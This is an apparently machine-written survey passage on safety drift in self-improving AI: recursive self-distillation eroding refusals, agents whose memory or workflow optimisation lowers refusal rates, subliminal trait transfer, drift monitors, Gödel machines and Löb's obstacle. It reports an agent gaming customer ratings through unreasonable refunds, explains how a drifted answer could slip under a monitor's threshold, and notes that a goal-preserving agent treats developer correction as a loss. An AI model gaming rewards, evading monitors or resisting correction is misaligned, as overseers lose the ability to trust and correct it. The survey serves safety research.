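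In a related mathematical model, Lam and colleagues treat drift as diffusion. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), they show that an agent's behaviour moves away from its initial state at a rate proportional to the variance of its experiences, unless something actively holds it back. Their simulations suggest a significant change after about 1,000 interactions, which the survey considers an order-of-magnitude estimate. The model covers agents that take in experience from their surroundings, so their loop need not be closed. Drift also need not lead to harm, because a diffusing agent could become more cautious.

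Li and colleagues observed drift towards caution in their unfinished work. They repeatedly trained a judge model on its previous judgements, without any external criteria for what counted as a good reply. The replies it assessed stayed the same, but its acceptance rate fell with every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, which would have made it a safer but useless gate.

Some observations are also weak evidence against the claim that safety always decays. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models kept the core keywords of their stated values through extensive self-modification. The paper warns that a model can keep the words while its behaviour changes, and calls for external tests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), by contrast, reports persistent safety losses over up to 800 steps, even when the agents learnt from harmless experience, but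 leaves open what happens over longer periods.

To preserve safety, a closed loop therefore needs some component that refers to safety, such as a frozen copy of the first model or a fixed set of tests. Such a component works best in situations the first model could already handle. For example, if the first model could not write working attack software, its attempts to do so may have been harmless. A more capable successor that copied its willingness to try could do real damage.

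## Safety drift observed in self-training, and theories of why it happens

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a preprint from October, reports that a training loop can begin with a model learning from its own refusals and end with one that complies with nearly every harmful request. The paper calls this progressive misalignment. Unlike the 20-round experiment in the previous section, this one includes control runs without recursion, so it gives better evidence that the loop itself causes the loss of safety.

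### A loop that starts from refusals

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt $x$ together with some extra text $f$, the cue, while the student sees only the prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model behaves as if it had read the cue. In one version, the teacher writes an answer $y$ and training reduces

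$$\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<k})\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\Big),$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. Each update treats the left-hand distribution as fixed and adjusts the right-hand one. In the other version, called on-policy, the student writes the answer and the divergence runs in the opposite direction. The loop is recursive because the updated model is also the next teacher.

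Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The cue was the word "Excellent", the sentence "I like Owls" or, as a control, an instruction not to help. Adding either of the first two cues to prompts did not increase the original models' compliance with harmful requests. The main tests used two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that did not include the training prompts.

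When the teacher wrote the answers and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. This took six passes through the prompts (120 updates) for Qwen3 and four (80 updates) for Phi-4. With the same cue, the on-policy version needed many more passes and reached 47–57%. The sentence about owls had similarly large effects, but the instruction not to help did not make the models less safe. Accuracy on school mathematics and instruction following did not decline, so the unsafe models would have passed a gate that tested only these abilities.

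These figures show the loop near its worst point, because the experimenters chose the pass with the highest harmfulness scores on a validation set. They excluded models that produced broken text more than 5% of the time. Further training eventually made the output incoherent.

Two controls, both using the "Excellent" cue, tested whether recursion was necessary. In one, the teacher kept its original weights, and compliance did not rise. In the other, ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance. The frozen teacher reused the same 20 answers in each pass, so this control does not separate the effect of updating the teacher from that of drawing new answers. Still, the result gives some support to keeping a frozen copy of the first model inside the loop.

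Praise from a simulated user had a similar effect to the fixed cues. When a frozen model played a friendly user who accepted refusals, Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 55% in the on-policy version. This user had to praise whatever Qwen3 wrote, including any harmful answers that appeared later. Such praise cannot explain why compliance reached 64% in the other version, where the user only stated a preferred style of explanation before seeing an answer.

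Harmless prompts chosen at random did not cause misalignment. To find harmless prompts that did, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated how a training step on each prompt would change the model's preference for compliant replies over refusals. Let $J(\theta)$ be this preference, averaged over a set of harmful requests, and let $\Delta\theta(x)$ be the change in parameters from one step on prompt $x$. The score is

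$$s(x)=\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta(x).$$

Training on the prompts with the highest scores raised SORRY-Bench compliance to between 53% and 83%, depending on the model and the version of the loop. The effect was much smaller on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, where the average harmfulness score reached at most 24%. The selection used a separate set of SORRY-Bench questions, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment shows that harmless prompts can damage safety if someone selects them for this purpose, but it does not show that an ordinary collection of harmless prompts will do so.

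The loop can also reduce compliance. In an on-policy run with five harmful and fifteen random harmless prompts, Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 14%. Within the Qwen3 family, the change in compliance rose with model size, from below zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 64 percentage points at 32 billion. This trend comes from one model family and one cue, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

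### Why the loop might amplify a harmless cue

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens and that recursion amplifies the change. Suppose, for illustration, that a model begins a reply compliantly 1% of the time, so the log-odds of compliance are about $-4.6$, and that the cue adds 0.3. With a frozen teacher, the student can only learn this one shift, which raises compliance to about 1.3%. If each round instead adds 0.3 to the previous student's log-odds, compliance reaches about 48% after 15 rounds.

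The measurements partly fit this account, since the trained models differed from the original ones mainly in the first few tokens. But the calculation assumes that the cue favours compliance from the start, while the actual cues initially reduced compliance or had no effect on it. Perhaps the cue made compliant openings slightly more likely without changing how the judge classified the full replies, or its effect may have changed direction as training changed the weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis and leave open which cues cause the problem.

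### Agents that change more than their weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had already found safety losses in several existing self-improvement methods. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's own changes lead to unintended or harmful behaviour.

One of these methods, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent coding tasks and learn by solving them. All the Absolute-Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested gave fewer safe replies to harmful requests after self-training. In new 200-step runs with two smaller models, the share of safe replies also tended to fall as training went on. The self-generated data contained no explicitly harmful material. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

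Some of these models started as base models, which usually have no safety training, so their decline does not show that self-training erased refusals that developers had taught them. A computer-use agent gives clearer evidence of such a loss. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

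Safety can also decline when a model's weights stay the same. Over three rounds, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from its past work and stored them in memory. With these memories in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, which recovered less than a third of the loss.

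Such a decline can be sudden. In a 100-round simulation of customer service, an agent's safety remained stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The experimenters tested the agent only every ten rounds, so their earlier results showed no sign of the collapse.

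In another experiment, Shao and colleagues optimised an agent's workflow for its score on programming exercises. The resulting workflow generated three solutions independently and chose among them. The refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. They found that the selection step could favour the more detailed solution, which made the output more dangerous when the request was harmful. The selection step resembles the filters discussed earlier, which can amplify a bad kind of output if it passes more often than the alternatives.

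These cases probably have different causes. Explaining a bad rule in an agent's memory takes no theory of neural network training, since someone can read the rule and delete it. Weights are harder to inspect, and there are two theories of how training them on harmless data can change a model's safety behaviour.

### How a trait can travel in unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues describe one such process, subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). In their main experiments, a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency towards harmful behaviour, generated only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, but the student still acquired the trait. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, but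 not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

They also prove a theorem about how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one gradient step to reduce some loss $L_T$, such as one that rewards praise of owls. The student then takes one gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. If both steps are small enough, the student's step also reduces $L_T$, unless the two steps are perpendicular.

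For squared error, the argument is short. Let $d=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ be the direction of the teacher's step and $\epsilon$ its size. On an input $x$, the teacher's output changes by approximately $\epsilon J_x d$, where the matrix $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student reduces the squared difference from the teacher's output. With a step size of $\alpha$, its parameters change by

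$$\Delta_S \approx \alpha\epsilon\, J_x^\top J_x d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta_S \approx \alpha\epsilon\,\|J_x d\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's step changed the output on $x$, even if $x$ has nothing to do with owls.

A toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both initially zero. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its fondness for owls is $b$. Raising $b$ to 0.1 in one copy, the teacher, makes it fonder of owls and also raises its output on number prompts to 0.1. A second copy, the student, learns to match that output by gradient descent, which changes both parameters equally. It ends at $a=b=0.05$, with half of the teacher's fondness for owls, after training only on numbers. A student whose output on number prompts was $a-b$ would instead end at $a=0.05$ and $b=-0.05$, so the same data would make it less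 fond of owls.

The theorem covers one small training step by each model, with the student imitating the teacher's full outputs. In the language-model experiments, students trained for many steps on filtered samples. Filtering could in principle weaken or reverse the student's movement towards the teacher, so the theorem alone does not guarantee the experimental result. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect, which can be tiny if the teacher's change barely alters its outputs on the chosen inputs.

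Recursive loops often meet the shared-origin condition, because each version starts from its predecessor's weights or from the same base model. Once one version has a harmful trait, its harmless-looking output could pass the trait on. However, this does not explain how the trait first appears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait, while their loop began with a model that refused all the training prompts.

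### Curvature as a source of new drift

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes how harmless training could cause a new loss of safety. The paper studies ordinary fine-tuning, but the same process could occur in each round of a self-training loop.

Their theory measures damage to a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the divergence between the original and the new model's answers to relevant prompts. It assumes that the original model performs the skill perfectly, so any change counts as damage, even greater caution. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the damage is approximately

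$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta ,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly changes in different directions affect the answers. If only a few directions have a large effect, most random changes do little harm. A random step of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ parameters causes average damage of about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/(2n)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities in all directions. This is very small if $n$ is in the billions and the total sensitivity is moderate.

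Fine-tuning does not move in random directions, though. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time $t$, the parameters change by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions while the second does, because the gradient changes as the model moves. Springer and colleagues assume that the model has only a few sensitive directions, that $g$ is almost perpendicular to them, and that the part of $Hg$ in those directions, weighted by their sensitivity, has size at least $\gamma$. They prove that the weighted movement in the sensitive directions is then at least $\gamma t^2/2$ minus a small term proportional to $t$ and an error of order $t^3$.

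This result may help to explain how a cue that looks safe at first could later cause harm. Springer and colleagues also claim that the damage must grow at least in proportion to $t^4$, but this does not follow. They square the movement to get a term of order $t^4$, but their approximation of the damage has an error of order $t^3$. When $t$ is small, the possible error is larger than the $t^4$ term.

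A model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows that the claim can be false. The model produces a number from a bell curve with variance 1 and mean $y-x^2$, and the safe mean is 0. The damage is then $\tfrac12(y-x^2)^2$, and at the starting point $x=y=0$ only changes in $y$ matter. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-x-2xy$. Its gradient initially points along $x$, but its curvature pulls the model in the $y$ direction, so all the assumptions hold with $\gamma=2$. Training gives $y\approx t^2$, as the result about movement predicts. However, $x^2$ grows almost equally fast, so although the model moves in a sensitive direction, it follows a curved path on which its behaviour hardly changes. The damage is only about $t^8/2$, which at $t=0.1$ is some 10,000 times smaller than the $t^4$ estimate.

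The paper's appendix has a version that limits how fast the sensitive directions can turn, but its proof leaves the same error of order $t^3$. The theory therefore shows that avoiding sensitive directions at the start is not enough to keep a model out of them, but it does not prove that a loss of safety is inevitable. The researchers did not measure $\gamma$ for a language model, because they think the calculation would take too much computation.

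Their experiments support the assumption that a few directions matter much more than others. They also computed an overlap score, which replaces $\Delta$ in the damage formula with the actual change in the weights. When training updated all the weights, the score separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones. It did not clearly identify a set of ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had chosen because training on them damages safety, and it did not track harmfulness under LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small additions to the weights. Since the score requires the weight change, developers can compute it only after training.

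The same harmless data affected two models very differently. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's average harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. For Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 1.11 to only 1.38.

### Why inspecting the data does not certify the model

A check that reads only the training data must give the same result whichever model trains on that data. But in subliminal learning, the same number sequences can transmit a harmful trait to one student model and leave another unaffected. Accepting the sequences would let the first student acquire the trait, and rejecting them would block harmless training for the second. A better content classifier cannot solve this problem, because the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. Developers could reject everything a related model has written, but this would rule out most recursive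 training.

Checks that take the model into account can do better. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmless instructions. They found that examples with large gradients, which call for large changes to the model, damaged safety most. Many were short-answer tasks for which the model would normally write a longer reply. They compared three selections of 3,000 examples from the same dataset, and the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after training on each.

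| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Choosing examples with medium gradients avoided most of the safety loss caused by random selection, without any curated safety data. In a separate comparison, examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but reduced average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore need not cause a large safety loss, and developers can reduce the risk by filtering the data before training. However, attacks still succeeded more often after fine-tuning than before, so passing the filter does not certify that safety is unchanged.

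Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using their prompt score, which also takes the model into account, as a rough filter. The score estimates the effect of a single update, so developers would have to recompute it as the weights change. It also needs examples of compliant answers to harmful requests, and could miss harms those examples do not represent.

Statistical gates, covered in a later section, test the finished candidate directly, so developers don't have to infer its behaviour from the data. The tests have to cover the prompts, memory and workflow that the system will use, because testing the weights alone would have missed the coding agent's loss of refusals.

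### A monitored loop that stayed under its threshold

*SAHOO* gives a more hopeful result. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. Quality scores rose by 18.3% for code, 16.8% for mathematics and 3.8% for truthfulness. The average value of the Goal Drift Index, which compares current answers with the original ones, was between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three areas, below the critical threshold of 0.44. The index is

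$$0.38\,d_{\text{meaning}}+0.12\,d_{\text{words}}+0.21\,d_{\text{structure}}+0.29\,d_{\text{distribution}} .$$

The first component compares numerical representations of the answers' meanings, the second compares word frequencies, and the third compares features such as length and use of lists. The last component measures how far the recent answers, taken as a whole, have moved from the original ones.

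The weights and thresholds came from a small calibration study, in which people labelled whether answers had drifted substantially. In one place the paper gives the study's size as 18 tasks with three cycles each, and in another as six tasks. The weights are those that best separated the labelled groups, and the thresholds balance missed drift against false alarms. Choosing them this way doesn't limit how harmful an answer below the threshold can be.

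The experiment has no unmonitored baseline, so it does not show that monitoring prevented any drift. *SAHOO* only supposes that a loop without safeguards "would likely" drift more. The averages are also low partly because the procedure ends a run once the index exceeds its threshold.

The loop also differs from the self-training experiments. Each cycle scored an answer against a reference solution, which supplied outside information about the correct answer, and used the result to write a new prompt. The paper does not describe any updates to the model's weights. The benchmarks covered programming, mathematics and factual questions, so the experiment did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

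Even within these limits, low drift did not ensure good behaviour. The truthfulness tasks had an average drift index of only 0.354 but produced 170 violations of the stated constraints, including 91 fabrications.

Under this formula, an answer can change drastically without exceeding the threshold of 0.44. Suppose a new answer has a meaning unrelated to the original ($d_{\text{meaning}}=0.5$), shares no words with it ($d_{\text{words}}=1$), and has a structural difference of 0.5. If the collection of recent answers has barely changed, the index is about $0.19+0.12+0.105=0.415$. A refusal could turn into a dangerous answer without exceeding the threshold, while a harmless rewrite in a new format might exceed it.

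*SAHOO* also derives a bound on expected drift, but assumes that the change in drift in each cycle is at most a constant times the change in quality. Under this assumption, a model whose quality score stays the same cannot drift. Progressive misalignment left ordinary abilities intact, so the assumption would be unsafe as a general rule.

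## Accepting a change only with a proof

A gate based on a drift index accepts a new version if its answers look similar enough to the old ones. A stricter gate would accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-changing system with such a gate. The system may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, and a theorem describes the quality of every rewrite it adopts.

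### How a Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer that receives inputs and rewards from its environment over a lifetime of $T$ steps. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, which chooses the machine's actions, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside and looks for useful rewrites of the whole software. In the standard version, the utility of a situation is the expected sum of all rewards still to come,

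$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\, s, Env\Big],$$

where $s$ is the complete state of the machine's memory, $Env$ the state of the environment, and $\mu$ the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. Nobody needs to know $\mu$ exactly, but the designers have to name a set of distributions that contains it.

All proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the initial software. Besides the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability, these describe

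- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
- the rewards for particular inputs and the costs of computing and acting
- the environment, meaning how later inputs can depend on earlier outputs
- the initial state of the memory, including the full text of the proof searcher
- the utility function $u$.

The searcher tests many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory currently contains, so they cannot insert an invalid step. Each program can also write a piece of code, called `switchprog`, that would carry out a rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a target theorem for some time $t_1$ in the near future:

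$$u\big[s(t_1)\text{ with switchbit}=1,\ Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\text{ with switchbit}=0,\ Env(t_1)\big].$$

On the left, the machine runs `switchprog` at time $t_1$, while on the right it keeps its current software and continues searching for other rewrites.

Suppose such a machine controls a robot arm and earns one unit of reward for every parcel it sorts. At $t_1$ it will have 7,000,000 steps left. Its current software takes 300 steps to compute a route for the arm and then 700 to move the arm. A rewrite could go from proposal to adoption as follows.

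1. One of the small programs writes a `switchprog` that would compute each route while the arm is still delivering the previous parcel, so that a parcel takes 700 steps instead of 1,000. It would also delete the proof searcher, because no software can make the arm itself faster.
2. From the hardware axioms, the program derives that installing the new software and computing the first route takes 1,400 steps. The other 6,998,600 steps are enough for 9,998 parcels.
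3. The program then has to limit the value of waiting. The old software would sort only 7,000 parcels, but the searcher might soon find a different rewrite. Writing out and checking another proof takes at least 20,000 steps, during which the old software sorts 20 parcels. After that, no software can need fewer than 700 steps per parcel. Waiting therefore yields at most 9,991 parcels.
4. Since 9,998 is more than 9,991, the proof ends with a target theorem. A checking routine confirms that the last line has the right form and that enough time remains before $t_1$. It sets the switchbit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and hands control to `switchprog`, which overwrites the old software.

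Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent (they do not lead to a contradiction), every such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. The machine therefore never takes a small gain that would prevent a larger one.

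This is weaker than it may sound, because the comparison depends on what this particular searcher can achieve in the time left. If the searcher is too slow to find anything else, almost any small gain beats waiting, and the machine may settle for mediocre software. Consistent axioms also don't guarantee that a rewrite is better in reality. The axiom "the arm never jams" is consistent with the others, but if it is false, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful and then sort fewer parcels after adopting it. If the reward counts only parcels, removing a slow collision check may be a provable improvement, even if it makes collisions more likely.

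The search can take an extremely long time. Suppose the small programs are built from ten possible instructions, and each added instruction cuts a program's share of the search time to a tenth. If the only program that finds a useful proof has 20 instructions and runs for a million steps, the search needs around $10^{26}$ steps, which would take about three million years at a trillion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because the slowdown, here a factor of $10^{20}$, does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. He expects the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first proof.

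The machine also ignores every improvement that it cannot prove, a loss that the next section shows to be unavoidable for sound automatic gates.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The parcel machine could assess its rewrite easily because the new software would never change again. A system meant to keep improving needs a successor that makes further decisions, and if the successor is more capable, the system cannot predict those decisions in detail. LessWrong's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they could conclude that it would play to win because they knew how it searched for moves. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about systems similar to oneself. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future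 versions even if they are far more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same. They call these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats. In the most obvious design, an agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same axioms. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving that it can rely on its successor's proofs, even though it relies on its own.

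Let $T$ be a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for "$T$ proves $P$". In words, Löb's theorem is that $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only for statements $P$ that it proves anyway. In symbols,

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box P\to P, \quad\text{then } T\vdash P .$$

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $P$". Gödel's method for turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers makes such sentences possible. If $T$ proves $\psi$, then $T$ also proves $\Box\psi$, because it can check its own proofs, and together these give $P$. This reasoning can be formalised in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi\to\Box P$. With the assumption $\Box P\to P$, this gives $\Box\psi\to P$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. $T$ therefore proves $\psi$, hence $\Box\psi$, and hence $P$.

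Now suppose that an agent wants to show that whatever its successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action $b$ only after proving it safe, so it can derive

$$\text{successor takes } b \;\to\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(b).$$

To conclude that $b$ is safe, the agent also needs $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)\to\text{Safe}(b)$, which says that if $b$ is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove $\text{Safe}(b)$ directly, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle. It would have to prove each of its successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. If it could prove the implication for all actions, it could prove every action safe, including destroying the laboratory.

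*a simple model of the loebstacle*, a short mathematical post, studies a sequence of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Each agent looks for proofs that an action has at least a certain utility, starting with high utilities. Suppose the next agent first looks for a proof that exploding has very high utility. No such proof should exist, but if arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, and the next agent would explode. To prove that its successor won't explode, an agent therefore has to prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do this from the axioms of arithmetic alone.

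A Gödel machine compares utilities instead of requiring safety, but it can run into the same difficulty. If the new software keeps a proof searcher, the software's value depends on which rewrites that searcher will accept, and the machine cannot rule out harmful ones merely because each will come with a proof. Schmidhuber answers a related worry by noting that a target theorem already takes all later self-changes into account. This is true of every rewrite the machine accepts, but it does not show that the machine can find proofs of target theorems for rewrites that leave it able to improve further. The optimality theorem might therefore hold for a machine that hardly ever changes.

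### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

One workaround is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ add to $T_k$ the assumption that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that reasons with $T_{10}$ can trust a successor that reasons with $T_9$, which can trust one that reasons with $T_8$. The chain ends at $T_0$, where the agent can't approve a successor with the same axioms. A longer chain allows more generations, but each can still prove less than the one before.

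Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions of endless sequences of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. But endless trust can lead to false conclusions. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if each theory in an endless series proves the next sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Each theory must therefore contain at least one false statement about the ordinary natural numbers.

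The theorem is called the Procrastination Theorem after a practical form of the problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and may leave this to its successor. If it can prove that some later agent will press the button, it may wait. Its successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that naive approaches either permit this error or fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites. They also showed that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, agents similar to Gödel machines can justify minor changes that leave most of their architecture intact.

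Another option, suggested in *Paradoxes of rational agency*, is to bar the machine from rewriting certain parts of its code. If the proof checker is among those parts, the designers only have to trust one fixed checker. But the machine then can't improve the checker, even if it finds a better version.

A third group of proposals changes the logic. Löb's theorem follows from self-referential sentences and three rules that say an agent believes what it has proved, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has those beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are allowed. It presents two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to give up or restrict self-reference or at least one of the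 three rules, which makes some ordinary inferences invalid.

Limiting the length of proofs does not automatically remove the obstacle, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

An outside checker with stronger axioms is the most practical of these solutions. A project on Reservoir, the package index for the proof assistant Lean, contains a loop in which a system proposes stronger theories. The system adopts each theory once Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that it is sound. In one step, the system moves from a theory that cannot prove its own consistency to one that proves the old theory consistent. The system gains deductive power instead of losing it, but only up to what Lean can prove. Lean cannot prove its own soundness, so people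 have to trust it on other grounds.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Even if an agent could trust its successor's reasoning, it would still have to decide what the successor should want. Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated this question formally in *Self-modification of policy and utility function in rational agents* (2016), and the basic argument is short. Let $\pi_u$ be the behaviour that maximises the expected value of a utility function $u$. An agent with utility $u_0$ that considers switching to $u_1$ compares the results by its present standard:

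$$\mathbb{E}[u_0\mid \pi_{u_1}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[u_0\mid \pi_{u_0}].$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_{u_0}$ is by definition the best behaviour for $u_0$. The parcel machine would not adopt a new goal that counts empty shelves as sorted parcels, since it would then sort fewer parcels. For the same reason, a Gödel machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, as Schmidhuber notes.

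This argument assumes that the agent foresees how new goals would change its behaviour, and that it judges the future by its present goals. An agent that judged the future by the goals it would have then would choose the goals that are easiest to satisfy. The argument also fails if the environment responds to the goals themselves. If someone offered to sort a million parcels in return for a change of goals, a rational parcel machine might accept.

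*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers agents with limited rationality. A simple example shows how undetected losses can accumulate. Suppose that goals are directions in a plane, that each agent acts in the direction of its own goal, and that the value of its actions for another goal is the cosine of the angle between the two. An agent that can't detect losses below half a percent may accept a successor whose goal differs by 5 degrees, because $\cos 5^\circ\approx 0.996$. After 18 such steps in the same direction, the latest agent's goal is 90 degrees from the first agent's, and its actions have no value by the first agent's standard. After 36 steps, they are as harmful as possible, although no agent accepted a loss of more than 0.4% by its own standard.

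If each step went in a random direction, the goals would drift more slowly. Comparing every candidate with the first agent's goal, instead of the latest agent's, would stop the drift before it reached 6 degrees. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal and undated analysis, also finds that an agent's errors in predicting its later choices carry over into the guarantee. In its model, the error adds to the final result without growing, but it permanently obstructs tiling unless it vanishes as the agent learns.

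A Gödel machine that requires a strict gain would reject the 5-degree step, because the step is a small loss when measured by the machine's present utility. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, under which the machine may adopt a change it has proved to be no worse. Goals can then change freely wherever the axioms imply that the change makes no difference. If the axioms rule out power cuts, for example, the machine may adopt any rule for what to do in a power cut.

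Preserving a goal also does not make it good. An agent that starts with a flawed goal has the same reason to protect it as an agent with a good one, and a developer's attempt to correct the goal counts as a loss when judged by that goal.

### What a proof about a neural network would need

To prove that a new version of a language model is better for its users, developers would need axioms about what people will ask, what they will do with the answers, and which consequences count as harm, and nobody has such axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects more generally to agents that rely on proofs. It argues that proofs about the environment, unlike those in pure mathematics, which do not depend on observations, rest on assumed probabilities, so their conclusions are no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

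Schmidhuber replies to this kind of objection that designers can include axioms for probability and uncertainty, and that machine-learning researchers already prove many theorems about uncertain environments. He is right, but such a theorem does not apply where its assumptions fail, as in the loops with a repeated random seed. Axioms that include probabilities can still be wrong about the environment.

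A network with fixed weights is also a mathematical function, and proofs about that function need no axioms about users. A Gödel machine may record the observed result of a computation as a proved line, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output. Developers can likewise prove what a model writes for 300 particular prompts, with fixed settings, by running it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof for all of them would have to use the structure of the network and a formula that separates dangerous answers from harmless ones.

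A step of gradient descent usually changes nearly all of a network's weights, so a proof about the old network does not automatically hold for the new one. A run with 100,000 steps would need 100,000 proofs if every step had to pass the gate. Statistical gates avoid this because they test only the finished candidate.

### Proofs about parts of the system

Proofs are much more practical when the property is narrow and the component is ordinary software. Programmers already prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues that such proofs can make self-changing systems manageable. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change with a proof. A small, trusted kernel checks the proof before the change takes effect, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

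Amin built an example in which programs can alter the interpreter that runs them. Each change has to be a conservative extension, meaning that programs that already worked must still give the same results. In the original language, `(2 3 4)` has no meaning because 2 is not a function. One accepted change makes it multiply the numbers, giving 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that 3 would still evaluate to 3.

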